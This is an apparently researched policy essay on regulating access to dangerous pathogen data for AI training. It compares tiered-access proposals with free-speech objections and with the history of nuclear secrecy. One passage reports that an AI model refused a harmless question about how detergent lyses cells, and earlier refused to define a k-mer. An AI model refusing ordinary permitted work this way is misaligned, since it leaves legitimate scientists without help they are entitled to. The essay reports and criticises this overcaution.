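The lead scientist would classify a project before it began, using a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body, much as people can appeal some decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress would also fund a secure computing platform so that small laboratories could comply, and user fees could help support it.

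Bloomfield and colleagues base this design on four principles, each a response to a fault they see in earlier oversight of research:

- Rules should be objective and easy to apply. Earlier policies on dual-use research asked scientists whether they "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious, which left too much to individual judgment.
- A neutral body should enforce them. The NIH has often overseen research that it also pays for, and has delegated much of the work to committees at the institutions doing the research.
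- Scientists should get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal.
- The rules should bind everyone, including companies that take no federal money.

The demand for objective rules is the hardest to satisfy. The definitions of BDL-1 through BDL-4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something, the same phrase that the authors criticize in the older policies. They leave the Board to replace it with precise categories. Until the Board did so, virologists would have to guess about AI models instead of pathogens, and most of them know less about AI models.

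The insistence on deadlines comes from experience with genetic privacy. The NIH requires its grantees to protect individual genetic data, and committees of NIH employees decide who may see them. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide, that scientists have called some decisions arbitrary or aimed at disfavored research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The people asking for pathogen data would often be working on vaccines or treatments, and similar delays would hold up that work.

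A guaranteed deadline would help only if Congress paid for enough staff to meet it. The law would also have to specify what happens when a committee misses the deadline. Automatic approval could release dangerous data just because the committee had a backlog, while automatic refusal would leave the scientist no better off than under the NIH system.

If Congress did not act quickly, Bloomfield and colleagues would have the NIH write a first version of the rules, as it did for human-subjects research. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, discuss grant conditions as one way to enforce such rules. Grant conditions would leave out private laboratories, contrary to the principle that the rules should bind everyone. The scheme would also fail in the long run unless other countries with major biology laboratories adopted similar rules, because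 American developers can get a dataset posted abroad as easily as one posted at home. The United States has unusual influence over whether they do, since most of the data in the higher tiers originate there, according to Rozenshtein and colleagues.

### Controls on tools as well as data

Other biosecurity researchers have reached similar conclusions but place more weight on other controls. In August 2026 the research organization RAND published nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the strategies include managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. Steph Guerra, RAND's lead author, wants large "biodata factories" to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the datasets that are easiest to misuse.

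Guerra is more worried about open data from universities and research institutes than about companies' data, which are often proprietary and therefore already restricted. This is a reasonable view of the present risk, but a company can change its mind and publish, which is one reason to include companies in the law. (RAND's agreement is not entirely independent support for BDLs, since two authors of *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* work at RAND or its European branch.)

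Writing for NTI in January 2026, Carter and Butchello propose controlling access to finished biological models. They distinguish between giving users the full model and letting them query it on the developer's servers. Query access lets the developer monitor use and keep safeguards in place, so users have to prove less to get it.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may query a hosted model |
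|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A general model trained on diverse genomes, without laboratory validation, would be at level 2. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new functional data would be at level 4. For level 2, a developer might check a user's email address and affiliation. For level 4, the developer might also call the user, look at their publications and confirm the project with their institution.

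Each scheme partly depends on the other. Carter and Butchello point out that if a model's code and training data are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can build an equivalent, so guarding the weights achieves little. Data controls don't stop a developer with legitimate access to the data from training a dangerous model and publishing its weights. But the NTI framework relies on funders, developers and hosting platforms to adopt it voluntarily, though it suggests that governments could later create incentives.

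Its interviews with developers are probably the best available evidence on how such controls work in practice, and the results are mixed. Staff at US national laboratories were confident that they could host models and verify users. Smaller organizations struggled with hosting costs and legal fees, and many journals and funders require scientists to publish their data openly. Turner, a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, adds in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that such committees reward open software and that most would give little credit for a managed release. Legal requirements could overcome reluctance to control access, but somebody would still have to pay for the hosting and legal work.

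Any vetting system also needs a test of who counts as legitimate. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual tests favor established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. *Know your scientist* proposes that universities and other research institutions vouch for their own staff, and that start-ups find an established institution to sponsor them. That would be efficient but would make a small company depend on a larger organization that might be a competitor. *The time window before biological AI spreads* raises the same question about OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, which gives trusted developers and government partners access to advanced biological capabilities. The paper argues that trust should depend on a person's role, competence and accountability, and should extend to scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks.

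### Would it have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Turner generally admires the BDL proposal but asks in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus bound to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks many of the early functional studies would have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

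The *Science* article recommends that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak, and Bloomfield and colleagues say policymakers should remove them for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. Turner replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become. A panel would have had to decide without that evidence, and a decision might have been needed before the panel could meet.

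Pannu's account of the pandemic suggests that a short delay might have done only modest harm. Pannu told Cognitive Revolution that designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, while clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. Vaccine companies would also presumably have had approved access to restricted data. The greater danger is probably to work that depends on many unapproved people seeing data immediately, such as a small laboratory noticing that a new variant evades a diagnostic test.

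The same account points to a gap in the exemption. Vaccine designers knew which viral protein to target because of years of research on the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Under the proposal, new research of this kind would happen between outbreaks, with the restrictions in force. An exemption for the virus causing the current outbreak would not automatically cover older data on its relatives. The Board could exempt whole virus families, but it would then be releasing much more of the data it was set up to protect.

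Releasing data in an emergency is also irreversible. Developers could keep training models on the data long after the outbreak ended, and the data would concern a virus that had just spread among humans. Turner wants an exemption that works quickly and does not depend on committee deliberations. A trigger written in advance, such as confirmed human-to-human spread of a new virus, would meet that need better than a panel, but it would occasionally release dangerous data for an outbreak that soon died out.

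### If ordinary sequences are enough

A more basic difficulty, which Bloomfield and colleagues concede, is that models may learn to predict how a virus behaves from sequences alone, without the functional data that the strictest tiers protect.

In the experiments they cite, Evo 2 and ESM3, a protein model, both did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers withheld viral data. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the kind of sequences that had been withheld made it better at predicting which coronavirus variants escape immunity. These results support the claim that training data matter. But they concern the kind of data in BDL-1, and the scheme would not cover the existing public sequences because they are not new. The case for the top tiers rests more on biological reasoning about why sequences should be insufficient.

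If that reasoning is wrong, the Board could tighten access to new sequences, but this would burden disease surveillance while leaving developers free to use the enormous archives already online. If it is right, functional data are scarce and costly enough that controlling them could make a real difference. Bloomfield and colleagues present the tiers as hypotheses and call for systematic tests of how adding or removing particular datasets changes what a model can do. Ideally, these tests would happen before Congress writes the tiers into law, although laboratories will keep publishing new functional data in the meantime.

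## The case against legal limits on what models may learn

Critics of legal limits make two arguments. Some think that no government should decide what people, or the tools they use, may learn. Others accept that certain data are dangerous but would rather regulate other things, such as orders for synthetic DNA. Only the second argument would weaken if those other controls turned out not to work.

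### The civil-liberties argument

In *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that a developer who selects training data makes an editorial choice, as a newspaper editor does. Barthold adds that Americans have a right to receive information from any source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read such propaganda, they may also read what a language model writes. It is unclear whether courts would apply this constitutional argument to training data, but the policy argument against limits does not depend on the answer.

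Barthold cites a poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, said they use AI to find information. A government that controlled what models learn would therefore influence what most of the public can easily find out. Barthold compares such a model to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where books vanish and revised editions replace them, but says officials could rewrite a model "quickly, silently, and at scale". People may never learn that a fact is missing from a training corpus, whereas they can ask for a banned book by its title. Barthold also warns conservatives and liberals that their opponents would sometimes hold this power.

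The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, regards AI as a tool for communicating and finding information, like the printing press or the internet. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that the law should punish people who cause harm, whatever tool they use. It also warns that fear of liability leads developers to suppress lawful answers and restrict what their models can do. Applying this argument to biology would mean prosecuting people who try to make weapons and leaving training data unrestricted.

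Both were writing mainly about other laws, such as limits on AI companions for minors and on election deepfakes. Their argument is strongest against a rule that would stop a model from learning from a paper anyone may read, because such a rule would protect no secret and would only make public knowledge harder to find. It is weaker against controls on new tables of virus measurements, which few people read but a biological model uses to produce scores and sequences. FIRE's preference for punishing wrongdoers also works better for fraud, where a court can order compensation for the victim, than for a pandemic.

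### The Corson report

Scientists had made their own case for openness decades earlier. In the early 1980s, senior US officials believed that American research was helping the Soviet Union build weapons, and they called for tighter controls on scientific papers and meetings. The Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences agreed to set up a panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University. The Academy published the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982, and it became known as the Corson report.

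The panel's 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense, so it did not speak only for universities. The members held security clearances and received three secret intelligence briefings, and six of them attended two more at a higher level. The panel's instructions listed artificial intelligence among the fields it might examine.

The National Academy of Sciences panel found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union and that a significant part of it did damage. But nobody showed the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The panel was confident that the Soviets had gained more through equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third parties. Published findings rarely gave quick military help, in part because Soviet weapons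 designers were conservative and worked in such secrecy that new science might not reach them. The panel worried more about "know-how", the tacit knowledge that visitors acquired by working in a laboratory for a long time and seldom by reading papers.

The panel also argued that controls would do harm within the United States by keeping scientists from learning from each other, letting errors survive longer, and driving the best researchers out of restricted fields. As an example of what openness could achieve, it cited the free sharing of information about transistors in the early 1950s, which had greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

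The National Academy of Sciences accepted classification for government-supported research that would demonstrably lead to military products soon, and identified a small "gray area" where milder limits might be justified. It said university research should face no restriction unless the technology met four conditions. The table applies these conditions to new functional data on a dangerous virus.

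| The panel's condition | New functional data on a dangerous virus |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly and moves quickly from basic science to application | Probably met, since developers can train on new data soon after publication |
| It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques | Doubtful, since the data are dual-use but are measurements, not production techniques |
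| Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit | Probably not met for a rival government, which would find a pandemic virus hard to target |
| The United States is the only source, or other friendly sources have equally secure controls | Probably not met, since laboratories abroad could publish similar data |

The data would stay open under this test. That result should not carry too much weight, because the panel designed the test with a rival superpower in mind, and biosecurity researchers worry more about small groups. Rewriting the third condition for small groups might well reverse the result. The fourth condition is harder to dismiss, because American secrecy does little to stop an attacker who can download the same data from another country.

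Even in the gray area, the panel's limits were much milder than the upper Biosecurity Data Levels. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part in a project. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the author submitted it for publication. It then had 60 days to request changes but could not order them.

The panel's findings are good evidence that officials can overestimate how much rivals gain from open science, but weaker evidence about AI. The panel cautioned that the Soviets were trying to exploit universities and that the danger could grow as academic research moved closer to finished products. It was also reassured partly because readers lacked practical skill, and a language model that answers follow-up questions may supply some of what a paper leaves out.

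### The 1985 directive

President Reagan turned much of this into policy on September 21, 1985, with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes proprietary research and product development. The results of federally funded fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the information. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

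The government had recently used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Physics Today noted that the directive ended such restraints on fundamental research but left a "loophole", since agencies could periodically review work in progress and classify it. The directive also dropped the Corson panel's gray area, so research was either open or classified. This may be why Harold Relyea's book *Silencing Science*, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), judged that the directive reflected the panel's advice imperfectly.

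The directive still appears to stand. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the directive's framework "has largely persisted". It adds that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the directive's principles in 2024 and considered them still valid, despite competition from China and closer links between universities and industry. The Pentagon had also reaffirmed the policy in a memo that the Association of American Universities reproduces in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

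Newer measures have mostly tightened rules on who takes part in research and who receives American technology. In January 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) barred fundamental-research awards to listed Chinese military companies and announced more vetting for foreign influence. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, accepts that efforts to protect sensitive science must respect Americans' rights and not unduly slow innovation. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reports that the strategy also increases restrictions on transferring know-how to China in fields including AI.

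For the pathogen-data proposals, the exception for statutes matters most, because it means NSDD-189 would not block a law from Congress on controlled access. The directive would be a more serious obstacle to the stopgap that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, in which the National Institutes of Health would write the first rules. Grant conditions that put unclassified data behind access controls look like the kind of intermediate restriction that the directive rules out. But a president could replace the directive, and the government has not treated it as an absolute bar, since it already has special policies for hazardous biological research.

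A newer policy conflicts more directly with the proposals. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal agencies must require grantees to make their publications and supporting data public without an embargo. A federally funded university virologist is therefore usually expected to post the sort of dataset that the proposals would restrict.

### Openness as a security asset

In a report on biosecurity, the Hoover Institution makes an argument like the Corson panel's. It warns that a United States that "rides the brakes" on biotechnology will lose its lead, and may then face threats that its scientists have never studied or depend on a hostile country for treatments. It also notes that infectious disease has caused about seven times as many American casualties as war. On those figures, a rule that slowed vaccine research could lead to many deaths even if nobody attempted an attack.

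This reasoning is convincing for competition between countries. If openness makes American science move faster, the country can stay ahead of a rival that reads all its journals. A lone attacker is not competing for scientific leadership and needs to succeed only once, so that leadership helps against the attacker only after someone has used it to develop vaccines, tests and other defenses.

People can also support rapid progress without supporting every experiment. The Hoover report cites laboratory accidents, including the one that led to the last smallpox death, in 1978, and expresses doubt that dangerous pathogen research can be made safe enough for its benefits to outweigh the risks.

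### Other places to intervene

Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach, partly because people could piece together nuclear secrets without AI. Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb, and the student John Aristotle Phillips both worked from public information. If ordinary people have models that can do the same, governance should perhaps "focus more on downstream interventions". This doubt is reasonable for knowledge that a capable model can piece together from public sources, but less so for measurements that nobody can obtain without running an expensive experiment.

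Voluntary filtering is the alternative closest to a legal limit on training data. A developer can leave out hazardous material, as the makers of Evo 2 did with some viruses, and change what it excludes for the next model. The papers stay public, and other developers can choose differently. Barthold's argument also supports this freedom, since an editor's freedom to choose material includes the freedom to leave some out.

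Voluntary restraint has a precedent in cryptography. By 1982 the National Security Agency was reviewing manuscripts under an agreement with researchers and negotiating changes before publication. The Corson panel thought the arrangement was unlikely to work in other fields because cryptography's situation was unique. One difference is that cryptographers could submit a paper to an agency full of specialists, while a developer filtering virus data has no comparable body to consult.

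Developers can also restrict who uses a finished model. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, would require users of models with high-risk biological capabilities to show that they meet biosafety standards. It also proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI. The agenda is partly aimed at hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that might cause harm unintentionally. GovAI calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defense but says it cannot replace measures against deliberate misuse.

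Screening DNA orders would catch some attackers later, when they try to turn a design into physical material. Companies that make synthetic DNA check both the customer and the requested sequence, as Edward You explains in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He represented the FBI when the government drafted its 2010 screening guidance, and he thinks the drafters did much better at identifying dangerous sequences than at understanding customers' intentions.

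The great advantage of screening is that it does not depend on which model produced a design or what data the model learned from. But the 2010 framework is voluntary, and lists of known dangerous sequences are likely to be less reliable for the new designs that an advanced biological model might produce. Making screening mandatory, as requested in the June 2026 open letter, would fix only the first weakness.

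Disease detection and medical countermeasures (tests, medicines and vaccines) would help even if every earlier control failed. The Hoover Institution wants the United States to become so good at them that an attack would achieve nothing. The same defenses would work against natural disease, a benefit it estimates could be worth nearly $1 trillion a year.

The country is a long way from this goal. According to the Hoover report, the United States had mask shortages and inaccurate test kits when COVID-19 arrived, and the 2009 swine flu infected about 60 million Americans despite a rush to develop vaccines. Better defenses are worth building whether or not the law restricts training data. But they may not exist for years, so it would be risky to rely on them as a reason to leave dangerous data open today.

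### What safeguards already cost biologists

Opponents of new limits can point out that existing safeguards obstruct harmless work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a small test they ran in September. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research how a soap-like compound breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step that makes it easier to sequence the microbes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick graded the older Claude's answer at 75% and the open-weight models' answers from 60% to 85%.

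This was one question with one grader, though Constantinides and Quick also say that Claude had earlier refused to answer basic questions such as what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence). The refusals came from safeguards that Anthropic applies when people use the model, not from gaps in its training data. They are therefore evidence against such safeguards, which are one alternative to data limits. They also suggest that strict refusals can push legitimate users toward open-weight models, whose developers have much less control over how people use them.

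A narrow limit on training data might bother these scientists less, because a model that had never seen functional data on dangerous viruses could still explain how soap breaks open a cell. A broad limit could be worse than a refusal, because a model that lacks some virology may give a confident wrong answer, while a scientist who gets a refusal knows to try another model.

### Guesswork and irreversible release

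Supporters of data controls reply that voluntary filtering leaves each developer to guess which data is dangerous. An AI company may employ few virologists and cannot easily tell which measurements would make a model more capable of harm. A cautious company may discard useful science while a careless one keeps the most dangerous data, and users of the careless company's model do not benefit from the cautious company's filtering.

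Opponents could answer much of this without accepting a prohibition by proposing that the government publish expert guidance on hazardous data, as it did for DNA screening, and let developers decide whether to follow it. The guidance would reduce the guesswork but would not bind a developer that saw a commercial advantage in ignoring it. It would also have to be fairly general, since a precise list of the most dangerous datasets would help attackers.

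The harder problem for opponents is that nobody can recall released data, so one developer's careful filtering does not stop others from using it. An agency can later lift a restriction it imposed by mistake, but it cannot take back a dangerous dataset it left open.

The asymmetry is not complete, because delaying a vaccine by a year also does irreversible harm. How much weight the asymmetry deserves depends on how many scientists a restriction would delay and whether withholding the data would keep the capability out of a model.

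## Did nuclear secrecy slow the spread of weapons?

The United States has kept nuclear information secret by law since 1946, so its experience is the obvious source of evidence about such laws. Whether the secrecy worked depends on what it was meant to achieve.

In the late 1940s, many scientists argued that nuclear secrecy was bound to fail. They said the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and Hiroshima had already revealed that. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that these scientists took the goal to be a permanent American monopoly. Generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, had a more modest aim. They thought a country starting from scratch would have to rediscover many industrial techniques, so secrecy would make it spend more and wait longer, and the expense might deter some countries altogether.

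The US nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. It is hard to judge whether secrecy delayed the spread of weapons, because that requires guessing how fast other countries would have moved without secrecy. Biosecurity researchers worry mainly about small groups, so they would also want to know whether secrecy has kept bombs away from people without state backing.

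### The physicists' silence

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government did. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, was asking colleagues not to publish on chain reactions because he feared that Germany would use the research. Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* records Wellerstein's view that the campaign had modest success. American, British and Danish physicists agreed to withhold their results, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused and made the central fact public by publishing a measurement suggesting that a chain reaction was possible.

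A second attempt at self-censorship went better. Quist recounts that the government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling information, and that an admiral told the physicists in April 1940 to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers went only to a few researchers, and journals would later print them with their original dates so that the authors kept credit for their discoveries. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), self-censorship took more than a year from the first attempt to become "fairly complete". Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that details of the discovery of plutonium stayed out of print until after the war.

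The best-known argument for this silence concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was scarce. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia got an encouraging result for carbon and withheld it. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, got a discouraging result for carbon. Germany pursued heavy water instead and never had enough. Quist suggests that the German program might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

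Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, for which they translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements. Bothe's figure was too high by about a fifth, mostly because he relied on an incorrect value that Fermi also used. But the German graphite was less pure than any that Fermi's team considered. Another German physicist found the contamination within months, and an army review in February 1942 acknowledged it but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel. The Americans had also nearly given up on graphite until they found a Pennsylvania company that used exceptionally pure petroleum coke.

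This rebuttal seems convincing. Fermi's figure matched one that Werner Heisenberg had predicted, though Park and colleagues think Fermi almost certainly got it by mistake. Publishing it might have helped the Germans a little, because Bothe might have looked harder for impurities after seeing it, but it would not have given them better coke. Germany also didn't have much of a bomb project to delay. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says that Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in about October 1941, so "only one party was actually running" in the supposed race.

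The silence also had an effect Szilard had not wanted. The absence of papers from American physics journals revealed that a secret project existed and prompted a letter to Stalin in April 1942, according to The New York Review of Books.

### How much time the spies saved

Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Wellerstein says they caught no spies there. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation (*David Holloway's Interview*) that Soviet scientists copied this design for their first test because their leaders wanted a bomb quickly.

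Most estimates of the time saved range from several months to two years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a later estimate of six months to two years. Holloway judged that stolen secrets cut months or even years off the program, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

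Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate how much time espionage saved the Soviets, because their scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves. As a rough comparison, he notes that the Americans took about 22 months to get from their first experimental reactor to a production reactor, and the Soviets took about 19. Saving three months would not have mattered much, but the comparison leaves out bomb design, where Fuchs helped most.

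Russians also disagree about who deserves the credit. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers said that their information had produced the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov reject this in *The Khariton version*. Yuli Khariton had led the Soviet design laboratory, so both he and the intelligence officers had a stake in the dispute. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote during the war that espionage let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

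If stolen information saved the Soviets one or two years, as these estimates suggest, perfect secrecy would have delayed their bomb only until about 1950 or 1951. Some American forecasts were close to this. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate of about five years. But it also quotes Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the project's main laboratories, saying in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

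Getting uranium was at least as serious a problem for the Soviets as getting information. In August 1945 they did not know where they would find enough of it. Kurchatov thought that the hundred tons of uranium oxide Khariton had helped find in a German town saved a year on the first reactor alone. By 1951, about half of the more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet project were mining or prospecting for uranium.

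### Three physicists and a student

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one without using secret information. The laboratory wanted to know what a country with modest resources could do, and called the project the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released records of the experiment.

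David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and anything in the open literature, but no classified material. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

Livermore had expected the work to take one year, but it took almost three. The laboratory evaluated the finished design in April 1967 in what it called a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled being told that the device would have produced an explosion of the same order as the one at Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design.

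This is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a basic design from competent physicists by the mid-1960s. But these physicists were unusually competent, in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known, they had twenty years of postwar publications to read, and they never had to build anything.

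The three physicists held security clearances, and their design was Restricted Data as soon as they produced it. The Energy Department still withholds even the list of public documents they consulted. Officials evidently think that knowing which documents to read is valuable in itself. Withholding a reading list would do little to stop someone using a language model trained on most of the open literature, because that person would not need one.

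John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student whose paper design the government classified in 1976, wanted to make a similar point. Zhang and Henderson quote him describing himself as an average or below-average physics student and arguing that almost any intelligent person could do the same. His design is weaker evidence than the Livermore design, which professional weapon designers assessed. Phillips wanted stronger safeguards on plutonium, and did not conclude that the government should guard information more closely.

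### What documents leave out

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a written design is far from enough to build a weapon, because much of what weapon builders know is tacit and cannot be fully written down. If everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to redo much of the work even if it had all the documents.

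In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of Los Alamos, whose physicists at first thought that the hard part of building a bomb would be producing the uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

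Dennis applies the argument to later programs, several of which had excellent information.

| Program | What it had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Stolen American plans | It needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project |
| Britain, after 1946 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | It had trouble copying the American bomb and developed a variant |
| Livermore laboratory, early 1950s | All the written knowledge at Los Alamos | Its first two tests failed |
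| Pakistan, from 1982 | Reportedly, Chinese blueprints and enriched uranium for two bombs | The gift seems to have had little effect on its speed |

The Livermore case is the most striking, because the new laboratory was in the same country and had access to the same secrets. But its designers were trying new materials and techniques, so part of the failure came from ambition. All four programs eventually succeeded, and Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

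Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, disagrees about how much skill the work took. In a comment on Wellerstein's essay, he wrote that once the Manhattan Project had the uranium or plutonium, what to do with it "was never very difficult". Los Alamos employed thousands of people, which is evidence against this view, though they were solving the problem for the first time and in a hurry.

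If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a leaked document does less damage than officials fear, but classifying it also achieves less, because an inexperienced team would have struggled even with the document. That would be a reason to watch people more closely than papers. Dennis notes that Iran seems to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach skills its own engineers lacked.

### Why there are so few bombs

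President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Mark and Scher mention this number, and the lack of any widely publicized report of a non-state group having a bomb, when they suggest that the success of nuclear secrecy "may be indirect".

This inference is weak because governments also controlled fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Wellerstein says that producing it is most of the work of making a bomb. The records of the Nth Country Experiment put the cost of a plutonium plant at about $60 million in the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. A terrorist group could conceivably recruit three good physicists, but it could hardly run a plant like that in secret. Many governments that could have afforded such a plant may also have decided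 that they did not want a bomb.

Cases in which only one of the two controls failed can help separate their effects. Design information has escaped several times, through Fuchs, the open literature and writers such as Morland. No known terrorist bomb followed, which suggests that a shortage of material stopped small groups. There is no well-known case of a group that had enough material but did not know how to use it, so secrecy about designs may be a useful second safeguard that nobody has yet had to rely on.

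Secrecy is easier to justify when it protects knowledge of how to make fissile material. Dennis reports that Pakistan appears to have learned uranium enrichment through A. Q. Khan's work at Urenco, a European enrichment company. That knowledge helped Pakistan overcome the main obstacle, whereas the Chinese blueprints apparently made little difference. On this evidence, the Energy Department's 2001 decision to classify private work on laser enrichment was probably a better use of the born-secret doctrine than trying to suppress a magazine article about bomb design.

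Controls on material were not perfect either. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union searched for uranium on a huge scale and eventually found as much as it needed. Secrecy and material controls delayed a determined superpower and raised its costs. For a small group, the material probably matters much more than the information.

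### What secrecy cost

Secrecy slowed American work too. Groves let people know only what they needed for their own jobs. Quist says this significantly delayed work at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Bush expected Russian spies to benefit from American progress while Americans learned little in return.

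British scientists had helped build the first bombs, but the 1946 Atomic Energy Act cut them off from American information, so Britain had to re-create much of what they had already seen.

Overclassification, the practice of keeping secrets that no longer need protection, is harder to measure because outsiders can't see what officials are withholding. In a small example from the Nth Country records, the National Security Archive has appealed the Energy Department's cuts to one report because the department may have removed information it had already released in another. Rigid legal categories can leave some information with too much protection and some with too little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* describes a 2011 request to Congress from Steven Chu, then the energy secretary. Some sensitive weapon designs had ended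 up as Formerly Restricted Data, which gets less protection, and the law gave the department no way to move them back. The federation would prefer to abolish that category and treat its contents like other classified information.

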